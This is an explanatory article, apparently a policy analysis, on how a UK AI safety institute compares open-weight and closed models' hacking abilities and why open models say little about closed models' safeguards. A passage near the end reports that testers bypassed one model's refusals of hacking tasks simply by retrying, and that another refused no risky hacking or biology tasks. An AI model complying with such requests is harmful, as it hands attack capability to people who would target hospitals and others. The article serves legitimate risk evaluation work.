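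A model that nobody in Britain can buy can still be used to harm people there. Someone who stole an American user's password could use the model to attack a British hospital. Testing Fable 5.1, the public version, would give AISI only limited warning, because the safeguards that stop the public from using the model for hacking would also hide much of what it can do.

### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

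AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gives both the same tasks, finds a closed model that scored about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to others that usually take an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it, in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer cyber ranges than short tasks.

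The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which put it five months behind that model. But it also completed the whole attack once, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it.

These estimates help defenders judge how soon attackers will be able to download a model as capable as today's closed ones. If open-weight models took four to seven months to match Mythos 5, which came out in June, they would do so between October and January. ENISA, which got access in September, would have had one to four months to prepare.

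Open-weight models are much less useful for predicting what the next closed model can do. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Closed models can also improve suddenly, as OpenAI's did on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. An institute that had studied only open-weight models would have had little reason to expect that improvement.

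Testing open-weight models reveals even less about a closed model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A closed model's developer can add classifiers, monitor users and ban those who misuse the model, whereas developers of open-weight models can't impose these safeguards on people who run their own copies.

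Those protections can differ even between two products built on the same model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI could not have learned whether Fable 5's safeguards worked by testing an open-weight model, even one that matched both products in ability.
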